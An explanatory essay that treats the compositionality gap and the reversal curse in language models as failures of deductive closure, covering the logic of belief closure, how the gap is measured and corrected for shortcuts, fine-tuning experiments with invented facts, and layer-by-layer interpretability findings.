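# The compositionality gap and the reversal curse as failures of deductive closure in language models

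## What it means for beliefs to be deductively closed

The compositionality gap and the reversal curse are two ways in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail to draw simple consequences from facts they have learned. The compositionality gap appears when a model answers two factual questions correctly but answers the question that combines them incorrectly. For example, it may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but give the wrong answer for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain the gap and examines between 202 and 595 real cases of it in each of six models.

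In the reversal curse, a model can state a fact in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, who Tom Cruise's mother is, and it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it did not name Tom Cruise.

The compositionality gap and the reversal curse both look like failures of deductive closure. A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains every logical consequence of its members, and an agent with such beliefs is a logically closed believer. No person is one, since people often miss consequences of what they believe, but philosophers and logicians often use the idealisation. It is easy to extend it to a capable model and assume that if the model has two facts, it also has what follows from them. How far that assumption holds depends first on exactly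 what closure requires.

### Closure under one premise and under several

Write $B$ for the set of things an agent believes. $B$ entails a proposition $q$, in symbols $B \models q$, when $q$ is true in every case in which all the members of $B$ are true. Then $B$ is deductively closed when, for every $q$,

$$\text{if } B \models q, \text{ then } q \in B.$$

"Closed" has its ordinary mathematical sense here. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. The whole numbers are closed under addition because adding whole numbers always gives another whole number. Likewise, a set of beliefs is deductively closed when it contains everything that follows from the beliefs in it. Such a set is infinite, because even the single belief that it is raining entails "it is raining or the moon is cheese", and any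 other sentence could replace "the moon is cheese".

Closure under one premise is the weaker requirement that if $p$ is in $B$ and $p$ alone entails $q$, then $q$ is in $B$. Closure under several premises adds that if $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are each in $B$ and together entail $q$, then $q$ is in $B$. The two differ because an agent might believe $p_1$ and believe $p_2$ without believing the conjunction "$p_1$ and $p_2$". Closure under one premise then doesn't require the agent to believe a conclusion that follows only from the two together.

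Suppose that believing something means being at least 95% confident of it. If $p$ entails $q$, then $q$ is at least as probable as $p$, so a careful reasoner who believes $p$ will also be confident enough of $q$ to believe it. But if two premises each have a probability of 95%, their conjunction can have a probability as low as 90%, so a consequence of the pair can miss the threshold. In a lottery with many tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but the conclusion that all of them will lose may be very improbable. Alspector-Kelly uses this case, the lottery paradox, to show how closure under several premises can fail where closure under one does not.

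This argument could justify only the compositionality gap, since the reversal curse involves a single premise. Even then, small doubts about two premises add up to only a slightly larger one, which would justify a little less confidence in the combined answer but not missing it almost every time. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a model that names a person's friend and gives that friend's birthday but fails on "What is the birthday of X's friend?" for a held-out group of people. Success remains very low in most of the settings the paper covers.

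### Belief, knowledge and two kinds of shortfall

Philosophers have argued far more about a related principle, the closure of knowledge. Alspector-Kelly's one-premise version is that, necessarily, if you know $P$, and believe $Q$ because $P$ implies it, then you know $Q$. Because believing $Q$ is part of the condition, the principle does not imply that someone who knows $P$ will believe $Q$.

The best-known disputed case about the closure of knowledge comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A zoo visitor sees a zebra and infers that the animal is not a mule in disguise. Philosophers disagree about whether the visitor knows this, having done nothing to check for disguises. A model that never gets from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono doesn't raise this question, because it never draws the inference. Its failure bears only on the closure of belief, provided that the facts a model can produce count as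 beliefs at all.

A set of beliefs can omit something it entails, or it can contradict it. Suppose $B$ entails $q$. If $q$ is absent from $B$, there is a gap. If $B$ contains the negation of $q$, then $B$ is inconsistent, because its members cannot all be true together. Someone with a gap may have no false beliefs and merely have fewer true ones than they could have inferred, whereas someone with inconsistent beliefs is wrong about something. In classical logic an inconsistent set entails every proposition, so closing it would mean believing everything.

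The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* notes that people criticise both faults, but criticise missed consequences mainly when they are obvious. Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher who founded the modern logic of knowledge and belief, thought it wrong to call someone inconsistent for knowing a theory's axioms but failing to state its distant consequences.

Models produce errors that look like each kind. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tabulates answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, after experimenters taught it deliberately false facts. One was that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Asked to complete "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is", the model wrote "Latvia", which is not a language, after ordinary further training on the new fact. After a more specialised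 editing method it wrote "Russian", which fits her real citizenship but not the new fact. The first answer suggests a gap in the model's beliefs, while the second suggests a conflict among them, if one reads it as a belief about Latvia's official language.

### Why the standard model of belief makes everyone omniscient

Closure entered philosophical logic less as a thesis that anyone defended than as a side effect. Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* represented what a person knows or believes by a set of possible worlds, complete ways that things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who cannot see into a yard but hears a hen clucking there. Her information leaves open a world with a hen and a dog and a world with a hen and no dog. The hen is in both worlds, so she knows about the hen. The worlds disagree about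 the dog, so about the dog she has no view. In general, writing $\text{Bel}_a\,\varphi$ for "agent $a$ believes that $\varphi$",

$$\text{Bel}_a\,\varphi \text{ is true at world } w \iff \varphi \text{ is true at every world that } a\text{'s beliefs at } w \text{ leave open.}$$

Closure follows from the clause above. Suppose that $a$ believes $p$ and that $p$ entails $q$. Then $p$ is true at every world $a$ leaves open. No possible world has $p$ true and $q$ false, so $q$ is also true at all those worlds, and by the same clause $a$ believes $q$. The same reasoning applies to two premises. If $a$ believes both $p_1$ and $p_2$, then both are true at every open world, and so is anything they jointly entail. The argument holds no matter how hard it is to see that $q$ follows.

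Logicians call this result logical omniscience, and most regard it as a flaw. Logical truths hold in every world, so every agent in the model believes all of them. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) points out that these include truths too long for the agent to take in. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* (Parikh, 2007) gives the example of Peano arithmetic, a short list of principles about the whole numbers. Anyone who knew these axioms would also know every theorem that follows from them.

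In 1962, Hintikka wrote that a person "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the statements are complicated. He first responded by reinterpreting the model. He held that someone who says "I know that $p$, but I don't know whether $q$" is not inconsistent, but that the position is indefensible, because an argument the person would accept could show that $q$ follows from $p$.

Jago finds the reply unsatisfactory because some entailments run through sentences too long for any physical agent to parse, so no argument for them exists that the agent would accept. If we require only that a proof exist, whether or not the agent would accept it, then "indefensible" means only that $q$ follows from $p$, which was the starting point. Jago's objection seems right, and it leaves the model describing an ideal that nobody has shown real believers approximate.

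Hintikka (1989) calls the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken". His later remedy allows the worlds a person considers possible to include impossible ones whose contradictions the person has not noticed. Another remedy, awareness logic, distinguishes implicit knowledge, which is deductively closed, from explicit knowledge, which includes only the implicitly known propositions the agent is aware of. The same distinction, applied to belief, is useful for describing how language models fall short of closure. If a model can name the performer of *Imagine* and that person's spouse, the answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is implicit in what the model can produce but need not be explicit.

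All of these repairs excuse believers for their limited capacity, such as when they run out of time because a proof is long or a sentence unwieldy. The compositionality gap and the reversal curse do not look like failures of capacity.

### The two inferences

Biran and colleagues write a fact as a triplet, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). In the notation of logic this is $R(a,b)$: $a$ stands in relation $R$ to $b$. A two-hop question is one whose answer requires joining two such facts, and the inference behind it is

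$$R(a,b),\; S(b,c) \;\vdash\; \exists x\,\big(R(a,x) \wedge S(x,c)\big),$$

or in words, $c$ is the $S$ of the $R$ of $a$. The middle item $b$ is the bridge entity, which the question never names; here it is John Lennon. When each relation has exactly one value, the inference shrinks to a single substitution. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) writes such questions as $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, with the example mother(singer(Superstition)). Given that the singer is Stevie Wonder, put his name in the inner slot, and what remains is a question about Stevie Wonder's mother. The compositionality gap is a rate defined over such questions: among those whose single facts a model all answers correctly, it is the share whose joined question the model answers wrongly.

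The reversal inference is shorter still:

$$a = b \;\vdash\; b = a.$$

The inference from "A is B" to "B is A" is valid only where "is" expresses identity. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can be reversed because exactly one person fits the description, but "Tereshkova is a cosmonaut" cannot, because there are other cosmonauts. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained only on "A is B" to produce A when prompted with B.

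The Tom Cruise example does not quite fit the formula. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is an identity, and reversing it gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother". Inferring "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" also requires knowing that a mother's male child is her son and that Cruise is male, which logic alone does not supply. Separately, Berglund and colleagues treat the example as tentative evidence because they did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, so they could not be sure it had seen the fact in only one direction. They used invented people in their main experiments, where they controlled the wording.

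Any competent speaker makes both inferences without noticing, even with the extra steps. Getting from "A is B" to "B is A" doesn't strain anyone's memory or patience. It would be ordinary for someone to fail to prove a hard theorem from the axioms of arithmetic, but we would need an explanation if they knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. When language models fail in this way, part of the explanation must lie in how they work.

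### How a language model holds a fact

A language model takes in text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of text. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train a chatbot further to be helpful in conversation, but it still generates text in the same way.

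Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the lists, partly by moving information between positions in the text. Developers fix the number of layers in advance, and the models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80. A forward pass runs the input through the whole stack once and produces the next token.

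A stored fact is one the model can produce from its weights without help from the prompt, while an in-context fact is written in the prompt. The distinction matters for the reversal curse because GPT-4, according to Berglund and colleagues, infers "B is A" perfectly well when "A is B" is in its prompt. The natural candidate for the model's belief set $B$ is its stored facts, and both failures appear when one asks for consequences of those facts. The match with belief is rough. Berglund and colleagues caution that training teaches a model to predict what people would write, so a model might in principle have inferred something and still not produce it.

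Researchers who want to know exactly which facts a model has learned can teach it those facts by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a small new set of texts. The facts are often fictitious, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) explains that a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about people who do not exist, so a correct two-hop answer shows that it combined the facts. With real facts, the model may have taken a shortcut. For example, it may name Yoko Ono as the wife of the singer of "Imagine" because it has often seen her name with the song's title, without using the fact that John Lennon sang it.

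It also matters whether the model may write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model allowed a chain of thought can first write that Nikola Tesla died at 86. The stored fact is now in context, so the model only has to look up element 86, which is radon. A model that must answer immediately has to find the age and use it without writing it down. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and most tests of the compositionality gap that aim to study a model's internal workings use it.

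On a set of such questions about real facts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought, but it still does badly on some of them.

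## The compositionality gap and how it is measured

Gemini 3 Pro's 60% was a share of all the two-hop questions in the test, so it doesn't separate two kinds of failure. A model may miss a question because it lacks one of the facts, or because it has both but fails to combine them. Only the second kind bears on deductive closure, which doesn't require anyone to believe the consequences of facts they lack. The compositionality gap isolates this kind of failure by leaving out every question for which the model gets either single fact wrong.

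### The gap as a ratio

Take one model and one list of two-hop questions. Let $K$ be the number of questions for which the model answers both single-fact questions correctly. Let $J$ be the number of those $K$ for which it also answers the joined question correctly. Then

$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{K-J}{K} = 1-\frac{J}{K}.$$

The numbers below are invented. They describe a smaller and a larger model that face the same 1,000 questions.

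| Invented example | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both single facts right ($K$) | 400 | 600 |
| Joined question also right ($J$) | 240 | 360 |
| $J$ as a share of all questions | 24% | 36% |
| Compositionality gap | 40% | 40% |

The larger model gives 120 more right answers, but its compositionality gap is the same. It knows more facts but is no better at combining the ones it knows. Someone who saw only the increase from 24% to 36% would wrongly conclude that the larger model was better at two-hop reasoning.

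The number of failures should be divided by $K$. Dividing it by all 1,000 questions gives 16% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger one, so the model that answers more questions correctly looks worse. The literature does not define the gap consistently. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) gives a verbal definition that could be read as a share of all questions, although its plotted results use the ratio above. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop in accuracy from single-hop to multi-hop questions, which is a difference between two percentages and need not equal the ratio.

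Even the correct ratio can mislead when one compares models, because $K$ differs between them. The larger model's 200 extra questions probably concern more obscure people and places, and weakly learned facts may be harder to use. Its 40% might therefore hide some improvement on the 400 questions that both models could attempt. Scoring both models on only those 400 questions would show whether it does.

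### The first measurements

Ofir Press and colleagues formalised the gap in 2022. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models consistently failed to answer these questions even though they could answer the two parts separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3. This was surprising because larger models were improving at almost everything else.

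Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement with newer models and 18 tasks. Some tasks were factual, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. Others involved arithmetic or words, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples for which the model knew every step was uncorrelated with the share for which it could also combine the steps ($r^2 = 0.00$).

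Part of that range may come from the prompt format. The prompts showed ten examples, such as book titles followed by years, and then a new title. They did not state the relation, so the model had to work out from the examples what the years stood for.

### Shortcuts and guesses make the gap too small

$J$ should count only the questions on which the model combined two facts, but in practice it counts every right answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 handwritten two-hop chains, one of which runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. A model can answer "Paris" without using France, because the Eiffel Tower and Paris are often mentioned together. In the invented example, suppose the smaller model got 80 of its 240 right answers this way. Excluding those 80 questions leaves 160 right answers out of 320, and the gap rises from 40% to 50%.

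Guessing has the same effect. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss a query about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson's name might have appeared alongside "United States" in a model's training text. The United States would also be a good guess without knowing her birth year, since it has hosted more Summer Games than any other country.

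One way to catch shortcuts is to remove part of the question and see whether the model still answers correctly. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, or gives her name when the prompt leaves out the song, its right answer to the full question may have come from a shortcut. Biran and colleagues filtered out such questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans) applied the same filter and tested 19 models on 1,500 questions each, sampled from the 71,569 in Biran's dataset. It kept only questions for which the model knew each fact separately. Many of the models got no immediate answers right in most categories of question.

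However, the filter can miss memorized answers. If a model's training text contained the full two-hop statement, the model may recite the answer when it sees the whole question but fail to answer when it sees half. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* similarly objects that this kind of filter leaves open whether the two facts appeared together in training, so a right answer could still come from memory.

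Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and discarded any chain whose first item and final answer appeared together in one of them. For the query above, this would be a document containing both Johansson and the United States. They also chose relations and facts carefully and removed cases in which a model could have guessed the answer or exploited a partial match. The resulting test, SOCRATES (from "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), has 7,232 cases.

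Models scored about three times as high on a version of the test that allowed shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also found that 85.3% of the celebrity questions Press and colleagues had used were open to shortcuts, so the early GPT-3 results probably overestimated the models' ability to combine facts.

On SOCRATES, the best models combined the facts in an immediate answer about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. These rates correspond to compositionality gaps of about 20% and 95%. Both groups of questions went through the same filters, so filtering is unlikely to explain the difference.

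This result makes it hard to assign a model a single compositionality gap. For the same model, a test with equal numbers of country and year questions would give a gap of 57.5%, while a test with nine country questions for every year question would give 27.5%. An overall figure therefore means little unless one knows the mix of questions.

SOCRATES relies on a search of 4.8 billion documents, which cannot prove that two names never appeared together in a particular model's training text, since developers of leading models mostly don't publish that text. Discarding every pair of names that occur together may also make the questions harder than those people usually ask, because the remaining pairs are ones that writers seldom connect. The scores are from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models do much better on at least some two-hop tests. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT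 reasoning* reports 60% for Gemini 3 Pro on questions where GPT-4 got 9.7%.

### Loose wording and shaky facts make the gap too large

Some errors inflate the gap instead. Biran's dataset includes the question "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" A band may record for several labels, and a label may have several founders. If a model recalls one label and the answer key lists another, the model may join two true facts and still be marked wrong. Balesni, Korbak and Evans told models to give their best guess when a question was ambiguous, but that guess may still not match the key.

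The wording of a question can change the measured gap even when the answer is clear. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested three small models on 20 chains in more than one phrasing. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B gave both facts correctly in all 20 chains. It answered 12 joined questions correctly in the first phrasing and 14 in the second, for gaps of 40% and 30%. Google's Gemma-3-1B also gave every single fact correctly. It answered 11 joined questions correctly in each phrasing, so its gap was 45% both times, but only 9 were correct in both, and four of the 20 chains changed between right and wrong.

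These figures are rough because, with so few chains, a single answer moves the gap by five points. When the models erred, they typically gave the bridge instead of the final answer, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Unstable knowledge, where a model gets a single fact right by luck or only in one wording, is harder to spot. The usual method counts the fact as known and includes the question in $K$, so if the model misses the joined question, it seems to have failed to join the facts. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the smaller model's 400 questions entered $K$ this way and the model missed the joined question on all of them. Without those 60, it answers 240 of 340 joined questions correctly, and its gap falls from 40% to 29%.

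Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly on several paraphrases of each fact and could also answer each sub-question on its own. The paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check. Without it, the failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

Some models still failed when their knowledge of the underlying facts was stable. On the simplest questions, which combine two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of 19. All three knew the single facts about equally reliably, so although the samples are small, unreliable knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

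These questions ask about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. A model must recall two dates and compare them, but no bridge entity leads from one fact to the other. The size of the correction may therefore differ for questions like the one about *Imagine*. The same reasoning still applies, because any test that checks a fact only once will include some lucky answers in $K$.

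### Testing with invented facts

Filters can only remove the shortcuts that researchers think of. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans instead taught models facts invented for the experiment. They wrote 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers about these people.

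They divided the chains into two groups. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and the joined question, answered both immediately and with a chain of thought, so the models saw many examples of combining two facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 paraphrases so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. That makes $(450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) \times 30 = 68{,}580$ training items. They then tested the models on the joined questions for the 243 chains.

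All four models learned the single facts and could combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they answered immediately. The researchers compared the models with chance in two ways.

The simpler comparison is accuracy. Llama and Qwen could output only answers from the test set. If the 243 answers were all different cities, random guessing would be correct about 0.4% of the time.

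The more sensitive comparison uses the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. A model might have learned something about where Russ's spouse was born without ever ranking Showing first, and a lower loss would show this. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions and measured the loss on the wrong pairings. For Llama and Qwen, the models for which they could compute the loss, it was almost the same on the real and shuffled answers throughout training, so these models gave the correct cities about the same probability as other couples' cities.

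This is a compositionality gap of about 100% on facts that the models had learned perfectly. The demonstrations made no difference either. Llama's immediate answers stayed at chance when it was trained only on single facts, without the joined questions.

Llama's immediate answers rose above chance when every training document that contained the first fact of a chain also contained the second, and when the prompt supplied the facts. Unrelated text about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts did little harm. Adding three other couples to the document lowered accuracy, and adding ten brought it to chance, although the loss was still lower than on shuffled answers.

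It isn't clear that the same-document result shows the model combining two facts. If Russ and Showing appear in one document, training can connect them directly, and the model no longer needs Hay. Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggest this explanation themselves. The result would then be an artificial version of the Eiffel Tower shortcut. Inventing the people doesn't rule out shortcuts if the text that introduces them puts both ends of the chain in the same document.

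Their last experiment gives the best evidence that models can join facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that linked made-up people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They used 17 sets of about 20 facts each, on topics such as programming languages and countries of birth. Then they asked about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document had connected him with Nadia.

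Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. When it immediately answered questions that combined the two, it was right about 20% of the time, compared with almost never in the experiment with two invented facts. Its loss was also well below the loss on shuffled answers. It did much better on some kinds of question than others. Balesni, Korbak and Evans regard this as definitive evidence that models can do two-hop reasoning without writing it out, which seems right.

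Llama's 20% accuracy is enough to show that it can combine facts, but it is also evidence of a large gap. If Llama knew both facts for about 65% of the questions, and its right answers fell among those, it combined the facts correctly on roughly 20 out of every 65 of those questions, or 31%. That would be a gap of about 69%. A model whose beliefs were logically closed would have scored 65%.

### Why invented facts may behave differently

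Invented facts rule out memorised answers. They also prevent a model from guessing by association, since Russ's name has no associations that would suggest Showing. The researchers know exactly which documents taught each fact and how often, whereas with real facts they would have to estimate both this exposure and the effect of associations.

Teaching a model a new fact can create its own shortcut, however. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* studies MQuAKE, a benchmark that replaces real facts with false ones and then asks two-hop questions. When the new fact is the last step in the chain, its final word is the answer to the two-hop question, and fine-tuning has just trained the model to produce that word. Fine-tuned models answer 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. When the new fact is the first step, the answer is something the model already knew about the new bridge entity, and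 accuracy is about 30% in all three models tested. The same models answer 51% to 54% of the same chains correctly with their original facts. For one model, 241 of the 300 standard two-hop test cases put the new fact last, so the overall score mostly measured whether the model could repeat what it had just learned.

The drop from just over 50% to 30% suggests that models handle fine-tuned facts differently from facts learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. This is a serious worry for any experiment with invented facts. A model's failure to get from Russ to Showing might result from how it learned about Hay, and we would then learn little from it about pretraining facts such as those about Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans give two reasons not to dismiss their result for this reason. Their models could use the new facts in a chain of thought, so they had learned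 more than strings of words. The reversal curse also affects both pretraining and fine-tuned facts, which suggests that models store them in similar ways.

A difference between pretraining and fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation either, because Llama did combine a fine-tuned fact about Nadia with a pretrained fact about Scala.

Whether a fact has ever been used as a step towards another answer may matter more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but its two-hop questions used only some of them. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions correctly if their second fact had appeared in two-hop training, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training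 continued.

This would explain both Llama results. People write about the creators of programming languages in many contexts, so the model probably used the fact that Odersky created Scala as a step many times during pretraining. The training data never used Hay's birthplace that way. The 450 demonstrations were about other couples, and in Zhang's experiment, practice with some facts did not help with others.

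*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* separates this explanation from the one based on fine-tuning. Its models learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people during pretraining, with five paraphrases of each. They answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of questions that required joining facts, so learning the facts in pretraining was not enough for the models to combine them. When the pretraining text also included two-hop sentences about some of the people, accuracy on new joined questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else.

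These were small models, with 124 million to 774 million parameters, and the only links between people were friendship and enmity. Real training text is far more varied, and it may happen to give models the missing practice in using many facts as second steps. On this account, whether a fact has been used that way in training matters more than whether it is invented. Zhang's result also implies that a model should fail to join a real first fact to an invented second one, since no text will have used the invented fact as a second step. Balesni, Korbak and Evans did not test this pairing.

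## How a model joins two facts in one forward pass

If a model can use a fact as a second step only after practice, something inside the network must differ between practised and unpractised facts. The model may lack a general rule of inference for starting a second lookup from the answer to the first. Or it may have the rule and both premises but store the second fact where the second lookup can't access it.

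### One question, layer by layer

A 32-layer model given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. In each layer, attention copies information into that state from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each state separately.

Because "the performer of" comes before "Imagine", the early layers can turn the hidden state at "Imagine" into a representation of John Lennon. Middle layers copy that information to the last token, "is". Later layers look up Lennon's spouse and make "Yoko" the most likely next token.

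Each layer runs once in a forward pass, in a fixed order. Suppose the model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layer 8. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" names him, so layer 8 can use his name. The two-hop question does not name him, so earlier layers must first work out that it refers to Lennon. If they do so by layer 6, layer 8 can still find his spouse. If the model identifies him only at layer 12, layer 8 has already run and the model can't go back to it. The lookup can therefore succeed only in a layer after the one that identifies Lennon.

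A chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written down a name, every layer of the next forward pass can use it.

### Finding the bridge inside the model

In 2024, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* looked for each step separately in Meta's Llama 2 models. It used the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and converts it into probabilities for the next token. One comparison was between "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and the same prompt about "Thriller". If the model was working out the singer, the logit lens should give Stevie Wonder a higher probability at the end of the song's title in the "Superstition" version.

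To test the second step, they adjusted the hidden state to strengthen the Stevie Wonder signal, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first test succeeded in 71% of cases at the best layer and the second in 64%, where chance is 50% for both. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 61%. That model showed a strong first-step signal, above 80%, for 34 of the 52 kinds of question, but a strong second-step signal for only 5. The models therefore seem to find the bridge more reliably than they use it. However, the second test adjusts one layer at a time, so it could miss a lookup spread over several layers.

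Biran and colleagues then used a technique called Patchscopes to measure where in the network each step happens. They copied the hidden state at "Imagine" from one layer and pasted it into an unrelated prompt that pairs names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The pasted state replaced the last name in the list. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the state contained the bridge.

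In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 13.5. The bridge appeared before the final answer in all six models.

When Llama 3 8B knew both facts but failed the joined question, the bridge appeared just as often (in 46% of cases) but three layers later on average, at layer 11.9. This fits the idea that the model finds the bridge too late. But the delay was smaller in three of the other models, between 0.2 and 2.1 layers, and in the remaining two the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes. These averages alone would be weak evidence for this idea.

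Biran and colleagues found better evidence in a second experiment. They took a hidden state from a later layer, pasted it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the forward pass continue from there. This back-patching runs the state through layers the model has already passed, without adding outside information. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. If back-patching can produce the right answer, the model had the second fact and a way to look it up, but the original pass did not bring the two together.

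The percentages overstate how often this happens, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes could be luck. Nobody could use the method to answer questions, because they would need to know in advance which pair to choose.

### Does the order always hold?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models work through a question one fact at a time. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J. For two-hop questions, they found the same order as Biran's team had reported. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at 10.1.

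This order broke down on longer chains. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first of the three bridges appeared at layer 5.6. The model is therefore very unlikely to have reached the answer by working through all three bridges.

Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many things associated with the words of the question, including possible answers, and that attention in the later layers selects among them. On this view, a hop-by-hop order is just the most common result. To test whether early recall matters, they disrupted the hidden states at different tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disrupting them at the subject of the question, but in Llama 3 8B it did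 much less.

GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on association. This is close to the shortcuts that inflate two-hop scores, and a four-hop question that a small model gets right is especially likely to have a shortcut. So the early answers might reflect which questions the models got right more than how they reason. The layered account still describes the usual route for two-hop questions, but there are others.

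### Answers that bypass the bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick found both routes in a single model, Llama 3 3B. They considered only questions where the model got the single facts and the joined question right. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank every token. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the bridge's best rank in any layer, so a best rank of first scored 1, second scored 0.5 and tenth scored 0.1.

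When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers in almost every example. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Across all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on whether the intermediate answer appeared.

The tasks differed in their geometry. A model represents each input token as a vector and also has a vector for each possible output token. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to fit one simple map from the input's vector to the answer's vector, then tested how well it predicted the answers to the other examples. The better the map worked for a task, the less often the bridge appeared, and differences in the map's fit accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in how strongly the bridge appeared ($r^2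 = 0.65$). If one simple map takes every input close to its answer, an intermediate step is largely unnecessary.

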